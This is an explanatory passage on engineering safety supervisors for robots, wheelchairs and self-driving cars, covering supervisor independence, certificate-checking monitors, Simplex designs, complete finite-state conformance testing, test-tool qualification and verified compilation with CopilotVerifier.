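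*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) distinguishes logging from requirements traceability, which links each requirement to the code and tests that address it. Logging the rule behind each decision would make those links easier to establish.

### Independence from the supervised system

A supervisor is structurally independent if no single fault can make the supervised system dangerous and also disable the supervisor. Dividing the software into modules does not achieve this. Spotorno and colleagues list what engineers still have to analyse, including interference through timing, memory and communication, and common causes of failure in sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and tools.

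*AVD* (Chandra, Thareja and George, 2026) describes a prototype wheelchair that a remote operator drives over the internet. Its main computer runs an operating system, four camera feeds and a web service, any of which may crash. A separate microcontroller runs one simple loop and drives the motors. The main computer sends it a "heartbeat" message ten times a second. By design, the microcontroller puts the motors in neutral after half a second without a message and applies the brake a second later, so a crash of the main computer should bring the wheelchair to a stop.

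On the prototype, the two computers still share power and wiring, and a surge from the motors could disrupt the main computer. The laser scanner feeds the main computer, so obstacle readings could freeze while heartbeats keep arriving. Chandra and colleagues observed a similar fault when vibration cut off the inertial sensor while the scanner and cameras kept logging. They have specified a check on each sensor's update rate but have not built it. The emergency-stop button also depends on the microcontroller, and would do nothing if the microcontroller froze with its motor output switched on.

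Chandra and colleagues found these weaknesses by listing ten kinds of fault and noting how the system detects each one, how it responds and whether the response has been implemented or tested. Most of the responses exist only as specifications. An engineer could look for shared parts in the factory in a similar way, by tracing every connection that the supervisor relies on and then disturbing each one:

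| Shared part | How one fault could affect both sides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A frozen scanner hides a person from the planner and the supervisor | Freeze the readings and check that the robot stops |
| Power | A voltage dip resets the supervisor while the motors keep turning | Lower the voltage briefly during movement |
| Processor and memory | The planner takes the supervisor's processing time or overwrites its data | Overload the planner and time the supervisor's cycles |
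| Clock | A stopped clock makes old readings look current | Stop or shift the clock |
| Communication | The planner's messages delay the stop command | Flood the network, then unplug it |

Sharing a part is acceptable if its failure leaves the machine safe. For example, the planner and the supervisor can share a power supply if the robot has fail-safe brakes, although the effect of a brief voltage dip still needs to be tested. Some shared parts, such as calibration files, do not appear on a wiring diagram. If the planner and the supervisor use the same calibration file and it gives the scanner's position wrongly by 0.3 m, both will misjudge where people are.

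Bennett calls the unnoticed breakdown of a monitor a dormant failure and recommends analysing it together with the monitored function. If the monitor and the function are not independent, the chance that they fail together may be much higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

### Why a monitor for a self-driving car is hard to keep simple

The factory robot's supervisor can be small because it stops for anything within 1.225 m, person or pallet. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that this approach fails for self-driving cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable, so small enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. It should also be tolerant, intervening only when necessary, and sensitive, preventing collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. In their view, a conventional monitor for a car cannot have all three properties.

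A monitor simple enough to verify easily may not be able to tell snow from an obstacle. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, picks up reflections from both. A simple monitor might brake when more than a certain share of the reflections are close. Suppose a motorcycle accounts for 8% of the reflections and heavy snow for 15%. With a threshold of 5%, the car brakes for snow, which is dangerous on a motorway. With a threshold of 20%, the car could hit the motorcycle. Telling them apart takes a filter that recognises snow, which makes the monitor much harder to verify. Recognising objects in camera images generally takes a neural network, which is even harder to verify.

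Existing systems fit this pattern. Jackson and colleagues observe that automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision, so it isn't sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance, can be both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception system, but that system is too complex to verify. The argument depends on how hard perception is at present, so it doesn't rule out a simple and accurate detector in the future. It also matters less where false alarms have minor consequences, such as in the factory.

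### Letting the controller supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose that the car's main controller do the difficult perception work and give the monitor evidence that the road is clear. Checking this evidence is much easier than producing it, as in Sha's sorting example.

For every proposed action, the controller submits a certificate. To continue straight ahead, it selects lidar points that cover the lane like a grid, leaving out any that it takes for snow. The monitor then makes three checks:

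- every point lies at least a stopping distance away;
- the points extend to all the edges of the lane;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

Each lidar point is evidence of a clear line between the sensor and the place where the beam was reflected. An obstacle closer than the stopping distance and bigger than the gaps between these lines would block at least one of them. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and leaves out its points, the grid has a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate. The design requires the sensor to sign its readings cryptographically so that the controller cannot invent points.

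Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in front of the car. It rejected certificates when the researchers had altered the controller to filter out the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, which they proved by hand to meet the specification. The controller's part has 2,162 lines, but 2,064 of those belong to two general-purpose libraries. The other 98, about three times as many as the monitor has, were written specifically to generate certificates. The libraries still matter, because a conventional monitor that filtered snow this way would have to rely on them.

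This design makes the monitor verifiable, but the monitor can still miss some obstacles. The argument covers only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the permitted gaps. If the gaps are 0.2 m across, a post 0.1 m wide can stand between two lidar points and go undetected. Thin horizontal objects are harder to detect because the lidar scans at fixed heights. Each certificate also describes only a single moment, so it does not rule out a vehicle about to cross from the side.

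Because the monitor relies on the controller for certificates, a bug that prevents the controller from building a valid one will stop the car even on an empty road. In a related system for checking lane markings, certificates were rejected when the paint was faded or queues of cars hid the markings. Jackson and colleagues demonstrated individual cases but did not measure how often the monitor would intervene needlessly in ordinary traffic. The lidar monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock that blocks the same beams.

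Other parts still have to be trusted, including the sensors, the low-level controls and the brakes. The experimental lidar system did not include signatures, although timing tests suggested that signing and checking 100 points would take only 1.4 milliseconds. The camera system did include them, and it rejected images more than 0.8 seconds old. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres in that time. Another version combined the camera with lidar to check that lane markings lie on the ground, but relied on the controller to work out where the ground was.

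Certificates make the monitor independent of the controller's judgement, but the two still use the same sensor. If the lidar has a blind spot and reports distant points there, the controller can build a certificate from false readings that passes the monitor's check. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor, with the controller choosing where to point it.

### Letting the two sides cooperate

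Perception Simplex, another design for cars, gives the safety layer its own simple obstacle detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this detector uses lidar and ordinary geometry instead of machine learning. The detector always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The formula also determines the highest speed at which the car can stop in time. The detector is therefore verifiable, and sensitive within those conditions, but it is not tolerant, because it can't tell which lane an obstacle is in and may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

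Synergistic Simplex tries to reduce unnecessary braking through two-way communication between the safety layer and the machine-learning layer. If the safety layer rejects a proposed action, it sends its constraints to the machine-learning layer, which then proposes another action. The safety layer checks that one too, and brakes if it also fails. The second attempt does not weaken the safety guarantee as long as there is still time to brake afterwards, because the car never carries out an unchecked action.

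Information that flows in the other direction is riskier. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. To tell these cases apart, it uses the machine-learning layer's estimate of the lane boundaries. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to rely on outputs that nobody can verify, so Bansal and colleagues work out when an exception is justified. They draw a graph of which functions depend on which, centred on the obstacle detector that the safety layer backs up. The safety layer may use a function if no path connects that function with the detector in either direction. It may not use anything that the detector depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether it may use functions that depend on the detector.

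Under this rule, the car stays safe if only the machine-learning obstacle detector fails, as it does in Perception Simplex. The designs differ when lane detection fails as well. Let *p* be the probability that the lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, *q* the probability that an unprotected obstacle fault does so, and *r* the probability that the lane fault also corrupts the safety layer. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the probabilities of unsafe behaviour when both functions have failed are:

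| Design | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *p* | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *p* + *qr*(1 − *p*) | 0.56 |
| Machine learning alone | *p* + *q*(1 − *p*) | 0.92 |

For example, the machine-learning layer may miss a stationary lorry and also misplace the lane boundary by a metre. Perception Simplex would still brake for the lorry, but Synergistic Simplex might place it in the next lane and only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees safety without correct lane detection, which a car needs anyway, just as it needs working brakes. They call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on the three probabilities and on how often both functions fail together.

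Their definition of independence does little to limit how often that happens, because two functions count as independent if neither depends on the other, even when both use the same camera and lidar data. In the experiments, a single end-to-end model produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections, so glare or a fault in shared processing could spoil both at once.

In simulation, cooperation reduced unnecessary stops. With an undetected obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the machine-learning system crashed in all ten runs, while the two supervised designs stopped every time. Bansal and colleagues tested the request for a second proposal in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. All the obstacles were stationary, and the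 sensors and lane detection were assumed to work correctly. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of cooperation but did not test the combination of faults in which it adds risk.

A safer way to use information from the supervised system is to let it trigger interventions but never cancel them. Suppose the factory robot's planner has a camera that can recognise someone kneeling below the scanner's beam. The planner could then send the supervisor a stop request. A mistaken request would waste some working time, but if the planner failed to detect the person, the supervisor would be no less effective than it was without these requests. However, this approach would not achieve the aim of Synergistic Simplex, which is to reduce false alarms.

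## Testing the code completely against a finite-state model

The scanner on the factory robot delivers ten readings every half second. The robot's supervisor distinguishes four classes of input, so ten readings can form more than a million sequences. Nobody can test every possible sequence, but seven short tests can establish that the code gives the right command for all of them, however long, if the code also satisfies a few assumptions that an engineer can check by analysing it.

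Tests alone cannot establish that a program matches its finite-state model. As *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains, if the longest test in a suite has *N* inputs, a program could behave as specified for the first *N* inputs and differently afterwards, and it would still pass. Testers therefore have to define a fault domain, which is the set of faulty programs they consider possible. A test suite is complete if it catches every faulty program in that set. The usual fault domain is all finite-state machines with at most a given number of states.

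### From the model to tests that a computer can run

Gleirscher and colleagues use complete testing for the supervisor of the welding workcell. Once the model checker has selected a behaviour, a tool called Yap translates it twice, into a reference model and into C++ code. Because the team would have to verify the code generator again whenever it changed, they test the generated code against the reference model instead, in five steps:

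1. Divide the inputs into classes. The conditions on the model's transitions define the classes, and in any given state, all inputs in one class produce the same output. For the factory robot, the classes are F (far), N (near), C (close) and R (far, with reset pressed).
2. Replace each class with a label, which turns the model into an ordinary finite-state machine with a short list of inputs. States that no sequence of inputs can tell apart are merged into one.
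3. Generate sequences of labels, with the expected outputs, by a method that guarantees completeness. Gleirscher and colleagues use one called the H-method.
4. Choose a concrete input for each label. C could become a reading of 0.8 m with the reset button released.
5. Run every sequence on the compiled code and compare the outputs with the expected ones.

A test harness carries out the last step using a small wrapper. For each label, the wrapper sets the supervisor's input variables, calls the supervisor for one control step and translates the result back into an output of the model. Gleirscher and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that the concrete tests are complete if the label sequences are complete.

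Because the harness runs compiled code, the tests can also expose errors that the compiler introduced, which an inspection of the C++ source would miss. Safety standards also require tests before a system enters service, even if its developers used formal methods to design it.

### Seven tests for the factory robot

The robot's rule table is small enough to work through by hand with the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow published independently in the 1970s. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe how it builds each test from three parts. The first part takes the machine to a chosen state, the middle part consists of arbitrary inputs, and the last part tells states apart. If the code may have up to *k* more states than the model, the middle part contains every possible sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs. In symbols, the suite is

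*P* · *I*^(≤ *k*+1) · *W*

where *P* is the set of sequences that reach the states, *I* is the set of inputs and *W* is the set of sequences that distinguish the states. The dots mean that the tester joins every sequence in one set to every sequence in the next.

The robot starts in Run, so the empty sequence reaches that state, and the single input C reaches Latched. The input F tells the two apart, because it produces "go" in Run and "stop" in Latched. Suppose for now that the code has no extra states, so *k* is zero and the middle part has at most one input. Starting from the empty sequence, this gives F, FF, NF, CF and RF. Starting from C, it gives CF, CFF, CNF, CCF and CRF. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a program that passes a test also passes every shorter test with which it begins, so there is no need to run F and CF separately. That leaves seven tests with 18 inputs in total:

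| Test | Expected commands | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| FF | go, go | F in Run |
| NF | slow, go | N in Run |
| RF | go, go | R in Run |
| CFF | stop, stop, stop | C in Run, then F in Latched |
| CNF | stop, stop, stop | N in Latched |
| CCF | stop, stop, stop | C in Latched |
| CRF | stop, go, go | R in Latched |

Suppose the code has at most two states and passes all seven tests. F produces "go" at the start and "stop" after C, so the code must be in different states at those two points, and these are its only states. The response to F therefore identifies the code's state: "go" means the starting state and "stop" means the state after C. Each test applies an input in a known state, checks the command, and then applies F to identify the next state. The tests cover all eight combinations of state and input, and each time the code gives the same command as the model and moves to the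 matching state. The code therefore gives the same commands as the model for any sequence of inputs.

The final F checks whether the code has moved to the right state. Seven shorter tests (F, N, R, CF, CN, CC and CR) would check the output of every transition with only 11 inputs, but they can miss a move to the wrong state. Suppose a programmer mistakenly releases the latch on N. The code still outputs "stop" for that N, but it moves to Run instead of staying in Latched. All seven shorter tests pass. CNF fails, because the last command is "go" when it should be "stop". In the factory, somebody who had come close to the robot could step back through the near zone and walk away, and the robot would start without a reset.

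Németh (2025), in *Model-based mutation testing for Finite State Machine specifications with MTR*, calls this a transfer fault. In an output fault, the command itself is wrong. Németh measured how often tests miss transfer faults by generating random machines with 5 to 50 states and redirecting one transition at a time to a wrong state. A single long test that crossed every transition caught all the output faults. It caught between 96% and 99.6% of the transfer faults in machines with five inputs and ten outputs, but only 80% to 98% in machines with two inputs and two outputs. With so few outputs, a machine in the wrong state is more likely to produce the right output by coincidence. Test suites from the HSI method, a relative of the W-method that also identifies the state after each transition, caught every transfer fault in both groups. The factory robot has only three commands, and in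 Latched three of the four inputs produce "stop", so it could easily give the right command from a wrong state.

### Allowing for a hidden state

Suppose instead that the latch releases on the second N. The code then has three states, because it has to remember whether it has already received one N, and the argument for the seven tests no longer applies. The code still passes all seven, because none of them contains two Ns. In the factory, though, anybody who walks back through the near zone is likely to produce several Ns at 20 readings per second.

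To allow for one hidden state, the W-method puts up to two arbitrary inputs in the middle of each test. The first can take the code into the hidden state, and the second can test its response there. Removing duplicates and tests that are just the beginning of longer ones leaves 12 tests of three inputs and 16 of four, for a total of 28 tests and 100 inputs. For one of these tests, CNNF, the correct response is four stops, but the faulty code ends with "go".

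A computer can process a hundred inputs almost instantly, and even at the robot's own pace they would take only five seconds. But each additional hidden state multiplies the number of tests by four, the number of input classes, so the robot's suite has 7 × 4^*k* tests for *k* hidden states. If the programmer stored the supervisor's state in four yes/no flags, which have 16 combinations, the code could have 14 more states than the model, and the complete suite would have about 1.9 billion tests.

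Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method's suites catch more faulty programs than the method's designers intended. The suite for *k* extra states catches any faulty program in which every state lies within *k* inputs of a state reached by one of the sequences in *P*, even if the program has far more than *k* extra states. For the factory robot with *k* = 1, up to seven further states can lie one input away from the states reached by the empty sequence and by C, so the 28 tests catch faulty programs with up to nine states, provided that every state is within one input of those two. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the suite for *k* = 2 covers such programs with up to 9,309 states.

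The result helps when a mistake adds many states near the ordinary ones. It does not help with a counter that changes the robot's behaviour after 1,000 readings, because those states form a long chain. Vaandrager and Melse do not yet know how often faults in real systems fall within the larger domain. They cite experiments on a train speed monitor and an airbag controller in which test suites from the W-method and a refinement of it detected significantly more faults than random tests, even outside the intended fault domain. These results are encouraging, but passing such a suite does not rule out faults outside its domain.

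### Checking the assumptions in the code

Testers who can only send inputs and watch outputs usually have no sensible way to put an upper limit on the number of states, which is why Vaandrager and Melse find the long interest in complete suites "somewhat surprising". But Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) had already pointed out in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* that the source code of safety-critical software has to be available for analysis. Engineers can find the number of control states there instead of guessing it.

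Gleirscher and colleagues can do much of this static analysis of the generated code with grep, sed and sort, ordinary Unix programs for searching, editing and sorting text. These tools are enough because the generator writes every rule in the same flat form and uses no preprocessor directives, which could change the text before compilation.

The first assumption is that the code is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. The generated code meets this assumption because its conditions match those of the model, and no two of the model's conditions can be true at once. Code that reads the clock or shares a variable with another thread would break the assumption.

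Next, engineers determine how many states the code has. Generated code has the same control states as the model. If a person wrote the code, engineers also have to look for other stored values, such as counters, that affect the output but may not appear in the list of states.

Conditions need particular care because the harness may try only one value from each class. Suppose the programmer typed 1.125 instead of 1.225 for the stopping threshold. If the wrapper always represents C by a reading of 0.8 m and N by a reading of 2 m, the code passes all seven tests, and all 28 as well. But it only slows the robot, instead of stopping it, when someone stands 1.2 m away. Eder and colleagues state that one value per class is enough if the code has no extra states and uses the same conditions as the model. Engineers therefore have to compare the code's conditions with the model's. Adding readings just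 inside and just outside each threshold would also take little effort.

Comparing the text of the code with the model can miss errors. If the code stores the distance in whole metres, a reading of 1.9 m becomes 1, and the condition "distance is at most 1.225" is wrongly true even though its text matches the model. In the welding workcell, the supervisor receives the range as a label such as "far", so the surrounding code must convert it from metres. That conversion needs its own tests, as does the code that detects a missing reading and passes it to the supervisor as C, because a sequence of labels cannot show that no reading arrived.

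The model must also specify a response to every input in every state. Németh used a model of the registration process for internet telephony that left many combinations of state and input undefined. The HSI method could not find inputs that distinguished the states, and its suite caught less than 4% of the transfer faults. Németh then added transitions so that each undefined combination left the state unchanged and produced no output, and the suite caught every transfer fault. Yap's reference model has similar gaps where the supervisor does nothing, and Gleirscher and colleagues fill them before generating tests.

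Finally, the code must not respond to inputs that the model lacks. In Németh's experiments, none of the methods caught any fault in which a machine accepted an additional input, because no test generated from the original model sends one. If the robot's supervisor still contains a maintenance command that releases the latch, the complete suite will not test it. A reviewer can find the command by listing everything the code reads.

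Peleska and Huang (2021), in *Test Automation*, recommend supplementing tests from a model with fuzz testing, a form of random testing that feeds a program unexpected or invalid data to try to provoke crashes or memory errors. They consider the two complementary because fuzz testing aims to expose vulnerabilities, whereas tests from a model mostly verify that the software meets its functional requirements.

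### What the H-method saves

The W-method applies its whole set of distinguishing sequences after every transition, so a model that needs three sequences requires three tests per transition. The H-method chooses sequences for the pairs of states that still have to be told apart at each point, and reuses parts of other tests where it can. According to Gleirscher and Peleska, it produces far fewer tests than the W-method.

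It saves nothing on the factory robot. Apart from the C that first reaches Latched, seven transitions need testing, and each needs at least one more input to identify the state it leads to. The W-method's suite already contains exactly that. The saving appears in larger models, where no single input can separate all the states.

Neither of the two Bremen papers on the welding supervisor reports how many tests its suite contains. Eder and colleagues do give a figure for a comparable component, the controller that decides when an autonomous freight train accelerates, coasts or brakes. Its model has six states and 28 input classes, which makes 168 combinations. The H-method generated about 600 tests, or between three and four per combination, each at most four steps long. A computer can easily run that many. If the engineers had been unable to rule out one extra state, a W-method suite would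 have been about 28 times as large.

A newer method, SPYH, produces even smaller suites, but Gleirscher and colleagues prefer the H-method because it is easier to understand why it selects each test, which helps when they have to justify the tool to an assessor. However, Vaandrager and Melse found counterexamples showing that suites from the H-method and SPYH do not always cover the larger fault domain that the W-method covers. In one of them, SPYH generated five tests for a two-state turnstile, allowing for one extra state, and a faulty five-state turnstile passed them all. This matters less in Bremen, where the static analysis rules out extra states. For code that nobody can inspect, the W-method's longer suite may be the better choice.

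Engineers can also reduce the number of tests by checking only whether the program satisfies a particular requirement, rather than whether it conforms to the whole model. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an example with three states and two inputs, *a* and *b*, in which four tests were enough to establish that a program satisfied one requirement. The complete H-method added a fifth test, *aaa*, which showed that the same program did not conform to the model, because its last output was 1 instead of 0.

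Eder and colleagues recommend running both kinds of suite. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires traceability between requirements, code and tests. They read the standard as requiring more than an argument that reviewers have approved the model and that the code is equivalent to it. For the factory robot, someone would have to record that CFF, CNF and CCF test the requirement to stay stopped, and that CRF tests the release by reset.

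Some of the generated sequences contain unrealistic movements. In CFF, a person is close at one reading and far away at the next, 0.05 seconds later. In one of the train tests, the train appears far from its destination, then close to it, then far away again. A faulty sensor can report such movements, and the supervisor must still respond correctly. The suite takes the shortest route to each state, whether or not that route is plausible. It is therefore good at finding errors in the logic, but Eder and colleagues do not regard it as evidence that the software works on its intended hardware.

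### Checking the tests

A fault in the test tools can hide a fault in the supervisor. If the harness skipped CNF, or reported a pass without comparing the outputs, the faulty latch would be certified and go into service. Gleirscher and Peleska consider possible errors in the reference model, the theory behind the tests, the program that generates them and the harness that runs them.

An error in the reference model is the most awkward kind, because Yap produces the model, the code and the wrapper. Suppose Yap mistranslated the selected behaviour so that both the model and the code released the latch on N. The suite's expected result for CNF would then end in "go", and the faulty code would pass. Gleirscher and Peleska propose checking the suite against the world model from which the behaviour came, which would reveal that the robot should have stayed stopped. The later paper by Gleirscher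 and colleagues relies mainly on translating each transition of the selected behaviour into exactly one transition of the reference model. That makes a mistake less likely, but it describes how the translation should work and doesn't check the result.

Engineers can check the theory with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *FSM Tests*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains formal versions of the W-method, the H-method, SPYH and several others, from which a computer can generate tests directly. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that even a proven algorithm may go wrong on a real computer, for example because an integer is too large for its register.

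They therefore use a separate validator to check each test suite instead of trying to verify the test generator. The validator checks that the suite contains every test that the theory of the H-method requires. If something is missing, the engineers correct the generator and run it again. Checking a suite is much simpler than generating one, so the validator is smaller and easier to trust. It also remains valid when somebody speeds up the generator. The two programs work differently, so a mistake in one is unlikely to conceal a mistake in the other.

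Gleirscher and Peleska test the harness using mutation testing. A tool based on the clang compiler makes many copies of the supervisor, each with a small deliberate change, and the harness runs the suite on every copy. As Németh explains, a changed copy is called a mutant, a test that detects the change is said to kill it, and the mutation score is the proportion of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. A mutant of the factory robot's supervisor might respond to N with "go" instead of "slow", or fail to set the latch. If the harness passes either mutant, the harness or the suite is faulty.

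Each surviving mutant has to be examined individually. A mutant that sets the state to Run when it is already Run behaves like the original, so no test can kill it. Another might stop the robot when the distance is less than 1.225 m, instead of at most 1.225 m. It behaves differently only at a reading of exactly 1.225 m, so it survives if the wrapper always uses 0.8 m for C. In that case the harness works properly, and the mutant lies outside the assumptions because its condition differs from the model's. Mutation testing also shows only that the tools detect the kinds of change somebody chose to make. Its users assume that competent programmers make small mistakes, and that tests which catch small mistakes will catch most complicated ones too.

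In their later workflow, Gleirscher and colleagues add a check on each run. The harness logs every test and step it executes, and a second validator compares this log with the suite. The comparison detects missing tests and added or changed inputs. But it compares only labels, so if the wrapper mistakenly translated C into a reading of 2 m, the log would still contain C and the comparison would succeed. The wrapper therefore needs its own thorough tests, as do the log validator and the parts of the harness that compare outputs and write the log.

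### Qualifying the tools

Regulators call this kind of evidence *tool qualification*. Gleirscher and colleagues use a factory robot as their example, but they follow the aviation rules in DO-178C and its companion DO-330 because they consider these the strictest and most specific available. They judge that a tool that satisfies these rules also satisfies the corresponding requirements in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and in ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots.

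As they explain the rules, a team that uses a tool's output can qualify the tool, review the output systematically by hand, or have another program check it. A manual review removes the need to qualify the tool, and so does an automatic check, provided the checking program is qualified instead. The Bremen workflow uses automatic checks for both generating and running the tests, which is why the two validators matter so much. The team qualifies each validator once, and the validator then checks every new suite or log.

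The rules also require more work for tools that could do more damage. A code generator can introduce an error into the robot's control software, whereas a test tool can only fail to reveal one that is already there. Gleirscher and colleagues place their test tools and validators at tool qualification level 4 (TQL-4), which covers tools of the second kind. Developers of a TQL-4 tool must document how they built it, write a full set of requirements for it and verify that it meets them.

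When the software under test belongs to the highest level of criticality, tests of the tool must cover all its requirements and achieve full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of its code. For every decision in the program, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the log validator rejects a log if a test is missing or an input has changed. One test needs a log with neither defect, which the validator should accept. A second needs a log with a missing test but no changed input, and a third needs a changed input but no missing test. A single log with both defects would not be enough, because the validator could reject it while ignoring one of them. A decision with *n* independent conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests.

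A tool that has been formally proved correct still has to be tested on the computer where it will run. The model checker that selects the supervisor's behaviour and the translation into a reference model must also be qualified under these rules. Gleirscher and colleagues leave the model checker out of their argument because researchers are still working out how to qualify such tools.

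## Proving that the code matches its specification

A complete test suite relies on a few chosen readings to represent all the others. A proof can cover every reading at once, because it treats the distance as an unknown and shows that the code gives the specified command for any value. If the programmer mistyped the factory robot's stopping threshold as 1.125 m, the tests might all pass, but an attempt to prove the code correct would fail. The proof tool could report a distance, such as 1.2 m, at which the code and the specification disagree.

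The supervisor in the factory runs as machine code, usually produced by a compiler. A programmer describes the behaviour in a more readable language, and the compiler translates it, often by way of C. A proof about the description may not hold for the machine code if the compiler introduces a mistake, so engineers also need assurance that the translation is correct.

### Three routes to verified code

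Engineers can verify the compiler itself by proving once that it translates every program correctly. CompCert is a verified compiler for C, and Vélus builds on it to compile Lustre, a language similar to NASA's Copilot. Vélus's developers proved every stage of the translation by hand in a proof assistant. According to Scott and colleagues, verified compilers have tended to take several people several years to build. Once such a compiler exists, a factory can use it to compile any number of supervisors without further proofs about the translation.

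Translation validation checks each output of a compiler instead of verifying the compiler itself. A separate tool compares the original program with the compiled one and tries to prove that they behave the same way. Someone has to run the tool again for every new supervisor, and it may fail to prove that a correct translation is correct. But the tool takes much less work to build than a verified compiler. Scott and colleagues built theirs, CopilotVerifier, in just under a year.

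An engineer can also write the supervisor in a proof assistant such as Lean and prove theorems about the same definitions that will later run. This avoids a separate implementation that might differ from the verified model. However, someone who knows the proof assistant must do the proofs for each new kind of supervisor. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean's compiler turns the definitions into executable code. The factory would therefore still have to trust that compiler.

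AI coding agents are making verified compilers easier to build. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes agents transferring the core of CompCert from one proof assistant to another in six weeks. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026), however, a coding agent building a verified compiler still spent the overwhelming majority of its time searching for proofs. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) compares optimisations that an agent proved correct once with optimisations whose results are checked on every run. The proved ones took significantly longer to develop, and changing them usually meant more proof work. A small team whose compiler is still changing will therefore probably do better to check the compiler's output on each run. A verified compiler makes more sense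 when the compiler is stable and many supervisors depend on it.

The two methods can also be used together. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes tools for nuclear safety systems that automatically check generated C code against its specification. A verified compiler translates the C code into machine code.

### How CopilotVerifier checks a monitor

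A Copilot program describes streams, which are sequences with one value per time step. The factory robot's latch could be a stream of true and false values that begins with false. The next value is true if the current input is C, or if the current value is true and the input is not R. The supervisor commands a stop whenever this next value is true, which matches the rule table. In the generated C code, the latch is one stored bit that each call to the function "step" updates.

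CopilotVerifier compares the two versions as follows:

1. The Copilot compiler generates the C code.
2. Clang, a widely used C compiler, translates the C into LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form between C and machine code.
3. A tool called Crucible executes the bitcode symbolically. It uses symbols in place of actual numbers, so its result is a set of formulas that describe what one call of "step" does for all possible inputs.
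4. A Copilot library translates the original streams into formulas of the same kind.
5. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic formulas can be true, searches for any case in which the two sets of formulas differ.

The proof must show that the stream program and the C program start in corresponding states, that one step from any pair of corresponding states leads to another such pair, and that both programs call the same trigger functions with the same arguments at every step. A trigger function acts on the monitor's decision, for example by sending the stop command. If all three conditions hold, the programs behave identically after any number of steps. Computer scientists call this kind of correspondence a bisimulation.

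For the latch, both versions start at false. The verifier then assumes that the stream and the stored bit have the same unknown value, and considers an arbitrary input. With two possible values and four classes of input, this covers all eight entries of the rule table. If the compiled code wrongly released the latch on N, the solver would report a counterexample in which the latch is set and the input is N. A tester would need the sequence CNF to expose this fault, because the test must first set the latch. The proof covers every state from the start, so it doesn't need such a sequence. It would also expose a counter that changes the robot's behaviour after 1,000 readings, provided it also treated the counter's value as unknown.

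Even small monitors generate many checks. For the thermostat that averages five temperatures, the verifier proves five facts about the initial state and 44 about each step. Ten of the 44 compare stored temperatures, and four concern the triggers for turning the heating on and off. The other 30 confirm that the code never reads or writes outside its array.

The user chooses how the verifier treats operations such as division by zero. In the default mode, the proof fails if the C code could do anything that the C language leaves undefined. In the other mode, the verifier accepts a crash if the Copilot program would crash on the same inputs. The default is better for a safety supervisor, because a crash that matches the specification still leaves the robot unsupervised.

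The drawback of covering every state is that some of those states can never occur. Scott and colleagues give the example of an index that alternates between 1 and 0 to select from a two-item list. The index is always valid, but the verifier treats it as an unknown number and cannot rule out an invalid one. The user has to supply the missing fact as an assumption. Each assumption should have a separate proof, because a false one could make the whole verification worthless.

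### Bugs found and monitors flown

While developing CopilotVerifier on examples from Copilot's test suite, Scott and colleagues found eight bugs in Copilot. Some made the generated C code access memory incorrectly, and others produced C that was invalid or behaved differently from the Copilot program. One affected signum, a function that gives the sign of a number. For zero, Copilot returns 0, but the generated C code returned 1. A monitor that used signum to tell whether a person was approaching or moving away would have reported a person standing still as moving. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight bugs. Scott and colleagues doubt that random testing would have found some of the memory errors, a few of which had gone unnoticed for a long time.

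The verifier has 1,854 lines of code, and the team added 871 lines to an existing Copilot library. The verifier is this small because Crucible and the SMT solver perform most of the verification.

In one case study, the team verified a monitor that warns a drone when another aircraft comes too close. The monitor raises an alarm only if the two aircraft are too close both horizontally and vertically, or soon will be. Part of the horizontal check is the time until the aircraft are nearest to each other. If **s** is their relative position and **v** their relative velocity, that time is

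*t* = −(**s** · **v**) / |**v**|²

For example, if the other aircraft is 2,000 metres away and approaching directly at 100 m/s, *t* is 20 seconds. The monitor stores no earlier values, so the only substantial thing to prove was that the C code raises the alarm exactly when the Copilot program does. The solver proved this in less than a second.

This proof does not show that the formula is right. If a programmer had left out the minus sign, *t* would be −20 seconds, and the monitor would treat the aircraft as moving apart. It would give no horizontal warning until the other aircraft was already within the distance limit. The C code would contain the same mistake, so the proof would still succeed. Someone has to check the Copilot program against the drone's requirements.

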